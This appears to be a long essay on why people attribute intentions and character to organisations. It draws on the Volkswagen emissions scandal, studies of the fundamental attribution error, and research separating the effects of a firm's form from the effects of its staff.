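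This case has all three kinds of evidence. Some engineers objected in 2006, and a supervisor who heard what the software was for had a clear chance to stop. He decided to continue and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. When parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road. They then refined the software to recognise a test from the angle of the steering wheel, which is how people behave when they want to keep a deception working. Two supervisors who learned of the problem told the engineers to destroy the document that explained it.

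The evidence also shows whose plan it was. The statement refers to supervisors by letter and places them mainly in engine development. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, devised a separate scheme for larger engines. American prosecutors later charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, with joining the conspiracy after learning of the cheating. He has denied this. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. Most of the company's employees had no part in the cheating, and the engineers also deceived the dealers who sold the cars as "clean diesel".

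"Volkswagen wanted to cheat the tests" is therefore a fair summary of a plan that identifiable people made, defended and hid. But a similar claim about Ford or NASA would have looked just as convincing to an observer who had seen only the fires, the explosion and the exhaust measurements. That observer could not have told at which of the three organisations people had made such a plan.

### Choosing the wrong remedy

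A regulator who misjudges a firm may do more harm than a commentator who does, because the regulator acts on that judgement. In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who interviewed American inspectors and managers of the firms they inspected, described three views of firms that break the rules. An *amoral calculator* breaks them whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected penalty. A *political citizen* breaks them because its managers think a rule is unreasonable. An *incompetent organisation* means to comply but fails through poor management or ignorance of the law.

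Three hypothetical foundries have not fitted the dust filters the law requires. At the first, the owner has worked out that a filter costs $30,000, while a one in ten chance of a $2,000 fine makes the expected penalty only $200. At the second, the safety manager believes that masks protect the workers equally well and that the rule wastes money. At the third, the maintenance supervisor left in March and nobody else knew the filters were due.

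| Picture of the firm | Inspector's role | Remedy | If the picture is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Police officer | Larger fines and more inspections | Managers who disagreed in good faith start to resist everything |
| Political citizen | Negotiator | Explain the rule, or adjust it | A calculating owner gains another year without a filter |
| Incompetent organisation | Consultant | Advice and training | Managers who object to the rule learn how to do what they still refuse to do |

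Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement based on any one of these pictures backfires when firms break the rules for a different reason. Critics of government can similarly disagree about why it works badly. *Civil service a victim or a villain* contrasts the views of Dominic Cummings, a British political strategist, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former American official. Cummings sees a bureaucracy devoted to preserving itself because elected politicians cannot dismiss its staff, while Pahlka sees one that politicians have micromanaged until it cannot do its job. Giving politicians more control would address the problem Cummings describes but worsen the one Pahlka describes.

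There is some evidence on how often organisations weigh costs and benefits before misconduct. Vaughan reports that Peter Grabosky reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found that they had done so carefully in only two. The sample is small and contains no private firms, and people who plan to break the law have reason not to write their plans down. Vaughan also cites a study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, whose executives admitted knowing that it was illegal.

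Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reviews two decades of research that began by assuming that firms calculate their response to penalties. Workplaces did become safer after federal safety inspectors fined them, but the size of the fine made little difference. Scholz's explanation is that a fine draws busy managers' attention to a danger they had overlooked and would themselves want to remove. The finding covers only the small fines that inspectors ordinarily impose, so we can infer little from it about how a company would respond to a fine large enough to threaten its survival.

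Scholz also found that inspectors reduced injuries more efficiently when they began by cooperating. They overlooked minor violations at firms with good records, punished deliberate offenders heavily, and returned to cooperation once a firm had shown good faith. An inspector who works this way does not have to guess correctly at the start which kind of firm it is. After a warning and some advice, the foundry without a maintenance supervisor will probably fit the filters, while the owner who did the sums will probably wait to see whether anyone comes back.

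The approach depends on inspectors seeing how a firm responds, and a firm can exploit a cooperative inspector by hiding what it does. In 2014, researchers published road tests showing that Volkswagen's diesels emitted far more than the legal limit. Volkswagen's staff blamed technical faults and offered a recall that they said would fix them. Californian officials tested recalled cars, found emissions were still too high, and threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. Volkswagen's representatives admitted the cheating in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests appeared.

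## Why do people see a single mind in an organisation?

Many people who read about the Pinto memo or the *Challenger* launch pictured a company or an agency that had weighed up the deaths and gone ahead. Two habits of thought could explain this. People may explain behaviour by character when circumstances would explain it just as well, and they may treat a group as if it had a single mind. The classic experiments on character and circumstances concern individuals, so applying them to firms takes some care.

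### An essay and a quiz

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion. They told some readers that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. On a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him), readers who thought the writer had chosen put the pro-Castro writer at about 60 and the anti-Castro writer at about 17. Readers who knew about the assignment still put them at about 44 and 23. Jones and Harris had expected the gap to disappear when readers knew about the assignment, but it only halved.

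People tend to infer a lasting trait from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Gilbert and Malone (1995) call this the correspondence bias, but it is better known as the fundamental attribution error, the name the psychologist Lee Ross gave it in 1977.

In the same year Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published an experiment in which pairs of Stanford students drew cards to decide who would ask quiz questions and who would answer them. The questioners wrote ten hard questions on subjects they knew, and the contestants got about four right. Students who later watched a re-enactment rated the questioner's general knowledge at 82 out of 100 and the contestant's at 49. Even the contestants rated the questioners at 67 and themselves at 41. Almost anyone can think of ten facts that a stranger won't know. Because the students had drawn cards for their roles, there was no reason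 to think that the questioners knew more, so the ratings were wrong on average.

Outsiders can mistake the demands of an employee's job for the character of the whole firm. An insurer's claims staff may seem distrustful because their job is to check claims, and its sales staff may seem generous because their job is to win customers. A policyholder who has dealt only with the claims staff could easily conclude that the insurer itself is distrustful.

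Gilbert and Malone argue that the bias has four causes. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because a regulator has just put a limit on lending. The applicant may not know about the limit (lack of awareness), or may know about it but think the bank could easily get round it (unrealistic expectations). An applicant who expects an excuse may read a neutral letter as a cold one (inflated categorisation). Another may decide at once that the bank is heartless and later make some allowance for the limit, but not enough (incomplete correction). The distinction matters in practice because a leaflet explaining the limit would help an applicant who had never heard of it but do little for one who thinks the bank could ignore it.

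### Is it really an error?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that the experimenters, rather than the participants, made the mistake in the essay study. The usual interpretation assumes that an instruction fully determines what people do, in which case we could learn nothing about a writer from an assigned essay. But people can refuse instructions. When another psychologist told students in 1980 to write in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70 per cent did so.

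An essay written on instruction is some evidence of what its writer thinks if people who disagree with the assigned position are more likely to refuse. Suppose an instructor tells 100 students to defend Castro. All 30 who support him write the essay, and so do 49 of the other 70. A reader who picks up one of the 79 essays should put the chance that its writer supports Castro at 30 in 79, or 38 per cent, rather than 30 per cent. The estimate would stay at 30 per cent only if all 100 students complied.

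Walker and colleagues put this into a model that allows for stronger and weaker influences. If *a* is the probability that someone performs an act, *s* the strength of the situation and *d* the strength of the person's disposition, then

*log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d*

Positive numbers make the act more likely and negative numbers make it less likely. The same arithmetic works for firms. Suppose half of all kettle makers are conscientious (*d* = 2) and half are careless (*d* = −1). With no outside pressure (*s* = 0), a conscientious maker would recall a faulty kettle 88 per cent of the time and a careless one 27 per cent. With a regulator pressing for a recall (*s* = 2), the figures rise to 98 and 73 per cent. An observer who hears of an unprompted recall should raise their estimate of the chance that the maker is conscientious from 50 to 77 per cent, but only to 57 per cent if the regulator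 pressed for the recall.

There is some evidence that people reason in this way. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro study in 1995 and asked their readers how likely supporters and opponents were to write such an essay, with and without being instructed to. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with these estimates. George Quattrone had found in 1982 that people who already know someone's disposition can give too much weight to the situation instead. A general preference for explaining behaviour by character cannot account for that, but the model can, because it treats this as the same inference in reverse.

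However, consistent reasoning can start from a false belief. A reader who thinks that half of all students would refuse the assignment, when hardly any would, may reason flawlessly from that belief and still misjudge the writer. Underestimating the force of an instruction is close to what Ross originally meant by the error, so Morris and Larrick's result is better evidence for people's logic than for their conclusions. The error in the quiz is also harder to excuse, because observers who understood how much the questioner's role helped would have given questioners and contestants the same rating on average.

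Yi Han, Yiming Liu and George Loewenstein tested whether people would back such judgements with money, in *Confusing Context with Character* (2023). Some players were given a game whose payoffs encouraged cooperation, and others a game whose payoffs discouraged it. Each player also decided how much money to share in a separate task, and other participants could pay to receive what a player from one game or the other gave away. On average they were willing to pay for a player from the cooperative game, although the games had been assigned at random. Experience of both games reduced this mistake, which suggests that people can learn how much incentives matter. Someone who has dealt with a firm under only one set of incentives may never get that chance.

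### Does "the company thinks" mean its staff?

People can see a firm as ruthless or kind only if they are willing to think of it as having a character. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) examined whether people who say that a company wants something are only talking about its members. They gave 116 students and staff at Yale eight short stories about groups. In one, an organisation builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part. In another, some members of a community association want punk music at an event and dislike classical, others want the opposite, and the association settles on classic rock.

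The researchers asked some participants whether the group had the knowledge or preference in question, and others whether any member or each member had it. Across four stories of this kind, participants tended to agree that the group had it, and agreed much less that any of its members did. Participants showed the reverse pattern in the other four stories. In one, all the members of a campaign against the death penalty also form a history society. Participants were much more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the history society did.

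These participants did not treat "the association prefers" as shorthand for "its members prefer". This counts against Quinton's view as an account of ordinary speech, but it doesn't show that the association has a preference of its own. Someone who agrees that the association prefers classic rock may only mean that its members settled on it by a procedure they all accept, as Ludwig would explain it.

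In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they read short statements. In one, a man called George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down. Another version replaced him with United Food Corp., and a third mentioned only the statistics. The researchers looked at three regions that are active when people think about other people's minds: the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the right temporo-parietal junction. All three were more active when people read about the man or the company than when they read only about the statistics, and activity in none of them differed significantly between the man and the company.

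With only 19 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. The participants also predicted what the man or the company would do, such as whether it would recall contaminated asparagus or cover the matter up, and again the researchers found no significant difference. But in that task the right temporo-parietal junction, the region most closely associated with thinking about beliefs, stayed close to its resting level for both the man and the company, so the lack of a difference there means little.

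The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been picturing people who worked at United Food Corp. This is the same problem as with the car and its driver, since the scan cannot show whether a participant had the company or its employees in mind. The results do suggest that people take the intentional stance towards firms so easily because they seem to use much the same mental processes for firms as for one another.

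### What makes a company look like one thing

A group's entitativity, as psychologists call it, is the degree to which people perceive it as a single unit. A football team has much more of it than passengers at a bus stop. Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, tested its effect on 117 students in the Tokyo area, who read about an invented food manufacturer. In one version, the departments worked together and the staff knew how each other's work was going, while in the other, the departments worked separately and the staff knew little about each other's progress. The students then rated how far the company and the people in it had various mental capacities. The researchers grouped most of these into agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as pain and joy.

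| Average rating (1–5) | Close-knit company | Loose-knit company |
|---|---|---|
| Agency of the company | 3.85 | 2.62 |
| Agency of its members | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Experience of the company | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Experience of its members | 3.59 | 3.58 |

The close-knit company received much higher ratings for agency. Earlier research had suggested that people who see more of a mind in a group see less of one in its members. In this experiment, the members' agency ratings fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The drop was clear in a parallel story about a university club.

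The students may well have been right about the company. Departments that share what they know can carry out a single plan better than departments that ignore each other, so a unitary model should predict the close-knit manufacturer better. Seeing a group as a unit is a mistake only when the group is less unified than it looks, and Tanibe and colleagues changed the company's actual coordination as well as its appearance.

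Effron, Kakkar and Cable (2022), in *Consequences of Perceiving Organization Members as a Unified Entity*, gave 635 Americans a mock news article about either Holiday Inn or Airbnb. Half of the articles compared the people who run the properties to a school of identical fish, and half to fish of many species, each swimming its own way. Participants then considered five things a proprietor might do, including posting fake reviews and breaking the law on smoke alarms. They blamed senior management more when the proprietors seemed to be a unit (3.30 on a scale from 1 to 5) than when they did not (2.88).

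The difference arose mainly because participants thought the managers of a close-knit organisation should have known about the misconduct and prevented it. Participants rarely needed to imagine that the managers had ordered it. Expecting this of the managers was sensible, because the article with the identical fish also stated that proprietors followed strict rules from the parent company and that a central algorithm coordinated their prices. Managers with that much control are better placed to stop a proprietor from cheating. To show that people are making an error, an experiment would have to change how unified the organisation looks without changing the managers' control, perhaps by giving the proprietors matching uniforms. None of these experiments had a right answer fixed in advance, as the quiz did with its random draw.

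Effron and colleagues also surveyed 601 people in New York, Chicago and San Francisco about Uber. Those who saw its drivers, managers and other staff as more of a unit blamed its management more when a driver overcharged passengers or when employees booked fake rides with a competitor. They also liked the company more, apparently because they thought a unified organisation would be more competent. A firm that advertises itself as one big team may therefore win customers but take more of the blame for one rogue employee. Because this was a survey, it can't show that seeing Uber as a unit caused either reaction. Some respondents may have known more about how Uber supervises its drivers.

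### The same act by a person and by a firm

People tend to judge an act more harshly if a business does it than if a person does. In one experiment, 735 adults in six countries rated how unethical it was to do ten things, such as avoiding taxes or negligently polluting a stream. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.92 for businesses and 3.72 for people. The gap is small, but it also appeared in several more experiments with Americans.

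One reason was that participants assumed a business had harmed more people than an individual would have, even when the description specified the scale of the act, such as ten gallons of insecticide in a lake. Of the findings on firms, this is the closest to a demonstrable mistake, since the same ten gallons should poison the same number of people whoever pours them in. Participants also thought businesses were more to blame for their actions, which is harder to call an error because one can reasonably expect more of a company with a legal department than of an individual.

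In a later experiment, 301 Americans learned that either a man called Steve or a company called Stuza had used a pesticide that gave some neighbours breathing problems. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the company's act at 5.30 and the man's at 3.66. Some participants also learned that a supplier had sent the wrong pesticide and accepted responsibility. Their ratings were 2.32 for the company and 1.85 for the man, a gap that could be due to chance. So people make a very large allowance for a firm's circumstances once they are told about them. This fits what Gilbert and Malone call lack of awareness better than it fits a stubborn preference for explanations by character.

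The subject of a sentence can also affect how willing people are to punish a firm. Another 176 students read about five cases of misconduct, such as selling food falsely labelled as organic. In some versions the culprit was "a business", and in others it was "an employee working for a business". Students offered to sign a petition to fine the business in 78 per cent of cases when the culprit was the business, and in 66 per cent when it was the employee.

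Firms can also seem to have feelings. Quintelier (2022), in *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, described an imaginary grocer called Alpha in two ways. One Alpha trained its staff and stood by its suppliers even if this reduced its profits. The other replaced its staff when it needed new skills and switched to whichever supplier was cheapest. In the first of five experiments, 82 participants rated how far Alpha had emotions and consciousness, giving the considerate version 4.94 out of 7 and the profit-seeking version 3.05. They rated the two versions nearly the same on agency, meaning intentions, free will and having a mind of its own, at 4.80 and 4.61.

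Ratings of the firms' agency differed somewhat more in the last experiment, which used a mock website, but ratings of their feelings again differed much more. In the three later experiments, participants also thought the considerate firm more deserving of protection from harm. Some participants may have called Alpha emotional only because they imagined kind people working there, so Quintelier asked separately about the employees' feelings. The answers did not fully account for the results.

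The ratings of agency are more relevant to predicting what a grocer will do. Participants saw about as much purpose in the hard-nosed Alpha as in the considerate one, and that purpose would be a fair guide to how the company treats suppliers. Ascribing feelings to it is riskier. A farmer who expects the considerate Alpha to be grateful for years of good service is relying on its managers and purchasing policy, and a new owner could replace both.

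### When nobody can tell who did it

In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit a bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. One company owned the ship, another operated it and a third, Maersk, had leased it. Knight and Goldstein (2026) use the case in *Ambiguous Actorhood* to illustrate how hard it can be for the public to identify the organisation behind an action when several companies are involved. They suspected that such arrangements reduce the damage misconduct does to a firm's reputation, and tested part of this idea on 802 American adults.

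Each participant read a short news story about tax evasion involving an invented financial firm called Fincorp. In one version, Fincorp acted alone. In another, a subsidiary evaded the tax, and in a third, a complicated joint venture that included Fincorp did. Participants then rated how much they blamed Fincorp, how far it had controlled and planned the scheme, and how hard it was to tell who was responsible.

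| Who evaded the tax | Blame for Fincorp (1–5) | Control and planning by Fincorp (1–7) | Difficulty of telling who was responsible (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fincorp alone | 4.62 | 6.48 | 2.18 |
| A subsidiary | 4.22 | 5.82 | 3.04 |
| A joint venture | 3.94 | 5.53 | 3.59 |

Participants blamed Fincorp less as the corporate structure became more complicated, though blame stayed high throughout. Even when Fincorp was named as the target of the tax authority's investigation, blame still fell to 4.27 in the subsidiary version and 4.09 in the joint venture version. Participants also thought the tax evasion itself was slightly less serious when a joint venture was responsible.

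Participants blamed the subsidiary (4.31) and the joint venture (3.80) less than they blamed Fincorp when it acted alone (4.62), so they did not simply shift the missing blame to those companies. Knight and Goldstein conclude that a fragmented structure reduces blame overall. But participants rated each company separately, so this is true of the average blame per company. Adding the ratings together would give more blame in the joint venture story, because it contains more companies.

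It is also unclear how much of the fall in blame is a mistake. A partner in a joint venture may have less control over the venture's taxes than a firm has over its own. If so, participants were right to blame Fincorp less. In a stricter test, researchers would tell every participant that the same Fincorp executive had ordered the scheme, and change only the number of companies the money passed through. If blame still fell, the fall would be much harder to defend.

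The experiment measured answers to a survey, not lost customers or a lower share price. Knight and Goldstein suspect that the protection is greater in real life, because news reports may leave out much of a complicated case. They accept that it may be weaker when the wrongdoing has identifiable victims, which tax evasion does not. Firms may also adopt these structures to reduce taxes or legal risks, and confuse the public only by accident.

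If people do lose sight of a culprit in this way, they make the opposite mistake to reification, because they miss a plan that somebody had. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, placed its illegal operations among more than 5,000 subsidiaries. Someone who examined the subsidiaries one at a time could have concluded that no one was in charge of the fraud, although courts later convicted several of the executives who ran it.

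## Is an organisation's success or failure due to its form or to its members?

A home-care nurse may miss a visit because the agency's rota put two visits in the same hour on opposite sides of town. If the patient's family decides that the nurse is careless without asking about the rota, they are making the fundamental attribution error, because the organisation is part of a member's situation. The students who watched the quiz made a similar mistake when they took the advantage of the questioner's role for general knowledge.

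People also make the opposite mistake of giving an organisational form a character, as when they say that hierarchies are timid or that self-management failed a company. Suppose ten home-care agencies abolish their managers and six close within three years. Someone who blames self-management may have overlooked that the local insurer cut its payments for every visit, or that most of the agencies' nurses were newly qualified.

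Overlooking the insurer is an example of the fundamental attribution error. The agencies are the actors, and the speaker explains their closure by a lasting trait, such as a lack of discipline, when their situation would explain it at least as well. Overlooking the new nurses is only analogous to that error, because nurses are part of an agency, not part of its situation, and a form is not an actor that could have a character. From the nurses' point of view, the speaker has reversed the usual error by giving the situation too much weight and the people too little. A statistician would call the mistake about the nurses confounding, which means crediting one cause with the effect of another that accompanies it.

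### Leaders blamed for the size of their groups

*The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) tested whether people blame a leader for the effect of group size, one aspect of organisational form. Participants played a game in which a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. In an example from *The Economics of Effective Leadership* (Weber, 2015), each player gets 200 points if everyone works flat out and 100 if nobody works at all, but a player who works flat out while somebody else does nothing gets 0. Working flat out is therefore worthwhile only if every other player can be trusted to do the same, and that trust is harder in a large group. If each player independently has a 90 per cent chance of working flat out, everyone does so 81 per cent of the time in a pair, but only 35 per cent of the time in a group of ten.

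The groups played eight rounds. After the second, the researchers picked a leader at random, who gave a speech urging everyone to work hard. Effort rose at first in both small and large groups, but the small groups eventually succeeded and the large ones failed, as in earlier studies. Participants rated the leaders of small and large groups equally right after the speeches, but by the last round they rated the leaders of large groups almost 1.5 points lower on a nine-point scale. In another experiment, members of large groups voted more often to replace their leader, even though doing so cost them a little money.

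Players in the large groups had some reason to rate their leaders lower. They had seen only one leader, one speech and one failure, with no small group for comparison, so the failure was some evidence that the speech had been poor. An employee who has only ever had one boss is in a similar position. But because the researchers chose the leaders at random, the lower ratings were wrong on average. Weber describes similar mistakes outside the laboratory. American voters reward and punish state governors for changes in the price of oil, and the pay of oil company chief executives also varies with the price, though neither governors nor executives have much control over it.

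Leaders do sometimes make a difference. Weber also describes a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, which are unlikely to depend on the economy. Economic growth often changed after the death, especially in countries where the leader had more autocratic power. How much one member matters can therefore depend on the organisation's form.

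### Following people who move

To separate the two causes, an observer needs to see the same people in different organisations, and people who change employers make this possible. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, followed over a million French workers in more than 500,000 firms and split their pay into several parts. Apart from characteristics that change over time, such as experience, their equation amounts to this:

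*outcome = person effect + organisation effect + noise*

The person effect is what someone takes from job to job, and the organisation effect is what anyone gains or loses by working in a particular place. Noise covers everything else, such as a lucky year. If nobody moved between two groups of firms, the equation couldn't be used to compare them, because any split of the difference between person and organisation effects would fit the data equally well.

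Suppose patients rate each home-care nurse out of 100. Nurses in self-managing agencies average 72 and nurses in hierarchical ones average 62, so self-management seems to raise ratings by 10 points. Some nurses who are typical of their agencies then change agencies.

| Direction of move | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managing to hierarchical | 72 | 70 | −2 |
| Hierarchical to self-managing | 62 | 64 | +2 |

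If the form were responsible for the whole gap, the average score of the nurses who left self-managing agencies would have fallen to 62, and the average of those who joined them would have risen to 72. But both averages changed by only 2 points. If the method's assumptions hold, 2 points of the gap are due to the form and the other 8 to the members, which means the nurses in self-managing agencies would outscore the others by 8 points if they all worked in the same place.

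Abowd and colleagues also worked out the error from leaving out one of the causes. In the simplest case, an analyst who ignores differences between people will estimate each firm's effect as its true effect plus the average person effect of its staff. For the self-managing agencies, that is 2 + 8 = 10, so the analyst attributes to self-management the 8 points that come from having good nurses. An analyst who ignores differences between organisations makes the opposite mistake, and will overrate a nurse who has always worked in self-managing agencies by 2 points relative to one who has always worked in hierarchies.

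In the French data, pay depended more on the person than on the firm. Differences between people accounted for about 90 per cent of the pay gaps between industries and about 75 per cent of the extra pay at large firms. Industries paid well mostly because they employed people who would have earned well elsewhere. Firms still mattered. Those that paid more for the same kind of worker were more productive and more profitable, while those that employed workers who were highly paid anywhere were more productive but no more profitable. These figures are approximations because computers in the 1990s could not solve the full equation for so many people and firms.

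Self-management accounts for 2 of the 10 points between the agencies, but saying that it "explains 20 per cent" of their differences can mislead, as Moghani (2026) shows in *When Is the Mover-Design Event Study Coefficient a Place-Effect Share?* Researchers usually measure how much outcomes differ by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the two forms are equally common, the averages of 72 and 62 are each 5 points from the mean of 67, so the variance is 25. If only the form differed, each average would be 1 point from the mean and the variance would be 1, or 4 per cent of the total. Yet giving every agency the same form would reduce the gap to 8 points and the variance to 16, a fall of 36 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is the average of these two answers, which differ because the better nurses work under the better form, so the effects reinforce each other.

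With many employers, even this reading holds only if the moves reflect the differences between organisations in the right proportions. For the same set of agencies, the estimate will depend on whether nurses mostly move between agencies with similar staff but different forms, or between agencies with the same form but different staff. When Moghani tested the condition on people moving between large Dutch firms, the data did not meet it.

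### How the calculation can go wrong

The method assumes that people do not move because of the noise. Suppose a nurse who usually scores 62 in a hierarchical agency slips to 57 during a family illness, leaves, and scores 64 in a self-managing agency. A comparison of the years just before and after the move would attribute 7 points to the new agency instead of 2. Abowd and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left it for later work. *Modeling Endogenous Mobility in Earnings Determination* reports two tests of the assumption on American data, both of which rejected it. Allowing for such moves increased the share of earnings variation due to people and reduced the share due to employers.

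The method also assumes that the person effect stays the same. But nurses who learn to plan their own visits in a self-managing agency may keep that skill when they move to a hierarchical one, which may be why they still score 70 there. The person effect would then include a skill they learned because of the agency's form. A longer record could help show this, because nurses who moved from a hierarchical agency to a self-managing one should keep improving after their first year.

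Another assumption is that an organisation has the same effect on everyone. An average gain of 2 points could mean that half of the nurses gain 12 points from self-management and the other half lose 8. People may also look for a place that suits them, so movers in both directions could gain. For example, nurses joining self-managing agencies might gain 5 points and nurses leaving them might gain 1. The effect of the form is half the difference between these gains, or 2 points, and the other 3 points of the joiners' gain come from a better fit. In the original example the changes were equal and opposite, which is some evidence that fit was not important there.

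Luck matters more when there are few movers. If only two nurses have ever joined or left an agency, one good or bad year can make it look excellent or dreadful, and agencies will seem to differ more than they do. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2020) found that this bias was severe in American and European earnings data. In uncorrected estimates, firms typically accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in earnings. Correcting the bias lowered that share and showed that high earners were more concentrated in high-paying firms than many earlier studies had suggested.

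Even when an organisation's effect is measured accurately, it is not necessarily due to the organisation's form. Self-managing agencies may also have richer patients, newer cars or a better founder. Some of the effect may come from colleagues, who are members too. In a 2025 study of life scientists who changed institutions, Amitabh Chandra and Connie Xu attributed more than half of a scientist's output to the institution, but about two-thirds of that to the presence of star researchers. A university that copied such an institution's committees and reporting lines would probably gain much less if it didn't also attract its stars.

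An organisation's form can also affect who its members are. If good nurses prefer to work without managers, a single agency that abolishes its managers may gain some of the 8 points by attracting them. If every agency in the country did the same, they would be competing for the same nurses, and the average gain would be closer to 2 points. A founder deciding for one agency and a health minister deciding for all of them could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same figures.

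### Star analysts and heart surgeons

Professionals often believe that they will perform as well after changing firms. Groysberg and Nanda, in *Can They Take it With Them?*, tested this for star securities analysts, who study companies and advise investors, using records from investment banks between 1988 and 1996. The performance of stars who changed employers fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was greatest for those who moved to weaker firms and those who moved without their teammates.

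The journal version of *Can They Take It With Them?* reports that star analysts who moved between equally capable firms also did worse, but only for two years. The simple equation cannot explain this, because if the person is the same and the two organisation effects are equal, the move should make no difference on average. The analysts must have lost something specific to the combination of the person and the old firm, such as knowing whom to ask for help. Those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline, which suggests that much of the loss comes from leaving colleagues rather than from leaving the firm's organisational form.

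Analysts become stars partly through luck, so their performance would probably decline somewhat even if they stayed. Luck doesn't easily explain why the decline depended on where they went and with whom. However, the analysts chose their moves, and a bank may be willing to hire a whole team only when its leader is exceptionally good. The results may also not apply to work that depends less on the employer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists and chefs can take their skills and loyal customers to a new workplace.

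When surgeons work at several hospitals, each surgeon's results can be compared across employers over the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, examined more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The researchers compared death rates after allowing for how ill the patients were.

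One surgeon's patients died at a rate of 0.7 per cent at one hospital and 6.8 per cent at another. Sicker patients explained only part of the difference, as the rate at the second hospital was still five times as high after adjusting for patients' health. Huckman and Pisano chose this surgeon as a striking example, so their wider results are better evidence. When a surgeon had recently done many more operations at a hospital (one standard deviation more), a patient's risk of dying there was 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with a typical risk of 1.8 per cent. A similar increase in the surgeon's operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

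Practice therefore seems to help surgeons mainly at the hospital where they get it. They may come to work better with the nurses and anaesthetists there, or a hospital may give its best staff to the surgeons who bring in the most patients. The data could not clearly separate these explanations, or show whether some surgeons and teams had suited each other from the start. The surgeon's own recent record still predicted patients' survival, but the hospital's overall record did not, perhaps because the two records tended to go together. Huckman and Pisano estimated that having each surgeon work at only one hospital, without changing the surgeons or the hospitals, would prevent about 12 of the roughly 600 deaths among these patients in Pennsylvania each year.

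### An experiment in Indian textile plants

A randomised trial can avoid many of the problems with movers because the researchers decide who gets the new way of working. The economists Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran one with 17 Indian textile firms between 2008 and 2011, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. *Does Management Matter?* reports that they gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared these with a control group. Because the choice was random, any difference at the start between the two groups' workers, owners or customers was due to chance.

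According to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business policies, the control plants received only a diagnosis of their problems. They typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined roles. Plants that also got help carrying out the recommendations cut quality defects by about a third and stocks by about a sixth, and raised output by an average of 9.4 per cent. Their productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year, and their annual profit by about $325,000. The researchers paid a reduced rate of $75,000 a plant for the help. Bloom and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, issued in 2011, put the productivity gain at 11 per cent.

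A firm's ways of working can thus make a large difference even when its people stay much the same. Market selection had not spread the better practices, though Alchian's argument might lead us to expect it to. Bloom and colleagues found that owners mostly lacked information about these practices, and that limits on managers' time seemed to prevent well-run firms from growing and driving out the others. The trial covered only 17 firms, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The plants also remained hierarchies, so the trial did not test whether a firm needs managers at all.

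It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the form and how much from what the managers had learned. A daily quality meeting is part of the form, but it may depend on one person who understands why it matters. When members of the research team returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. Changes of manager were often given as a reason. But the treated plants still used clearly more of the practices than the control plants, so the practices had partly outlasted the people who introduced them.

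### Companies without bosses

Holacracy is a system of written rules for running a company without people managers. The software company Ternary developed it, and the online shoe retailer Zappos adopted it in 2013. Employees hold defined roles, decide how to carry them out, and can propose changes to the roles in their work group. Two years after the change, the average Zappos employee had 7.4 roles instead of one. Tony Hsieh, the chief executive, had noticed that output per employee fell as the company grew, whereas cities become more productive per person as they grow. He hoped that self-organisation would make Zappos more like a city.

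Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, reviewed 95 articles on ways to reduce hierarchy. They define a self-managing organisation as one that radically decentralises authority through formal rules that apply to everyone in it, so that nobody can overrule an employee merely by being the boss. Few of the organisations in earlier research met this definition. Lee and Edmondson compared Zappos with two others that did: Morning Star, a tomato processor whose employees negotiate contracts with one another, and Valve, a computer game maker whose employees choose their own projects.

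| How far employees decide | Zappos | Morning Star | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to do their work | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Who works on what | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| How to organise the work | Fully | Partly | Fully |
| Pay, hiring and dismissal | Not at all | Partly | Partly |
| Company strategy | Not at all | Not at all | Partly |

"Self-management" therefore covers several different forms, which makes it harder to attribute a character to any of them. We could learn little from a failure at Valve about the detailed written roles at Zappos, because Valve has nothing like them. The written form can also differ from what people do. Informal status strongly influences decisions at Valve, and one former employee compared working there to high school, with its "popular kids" and "trouble makers".

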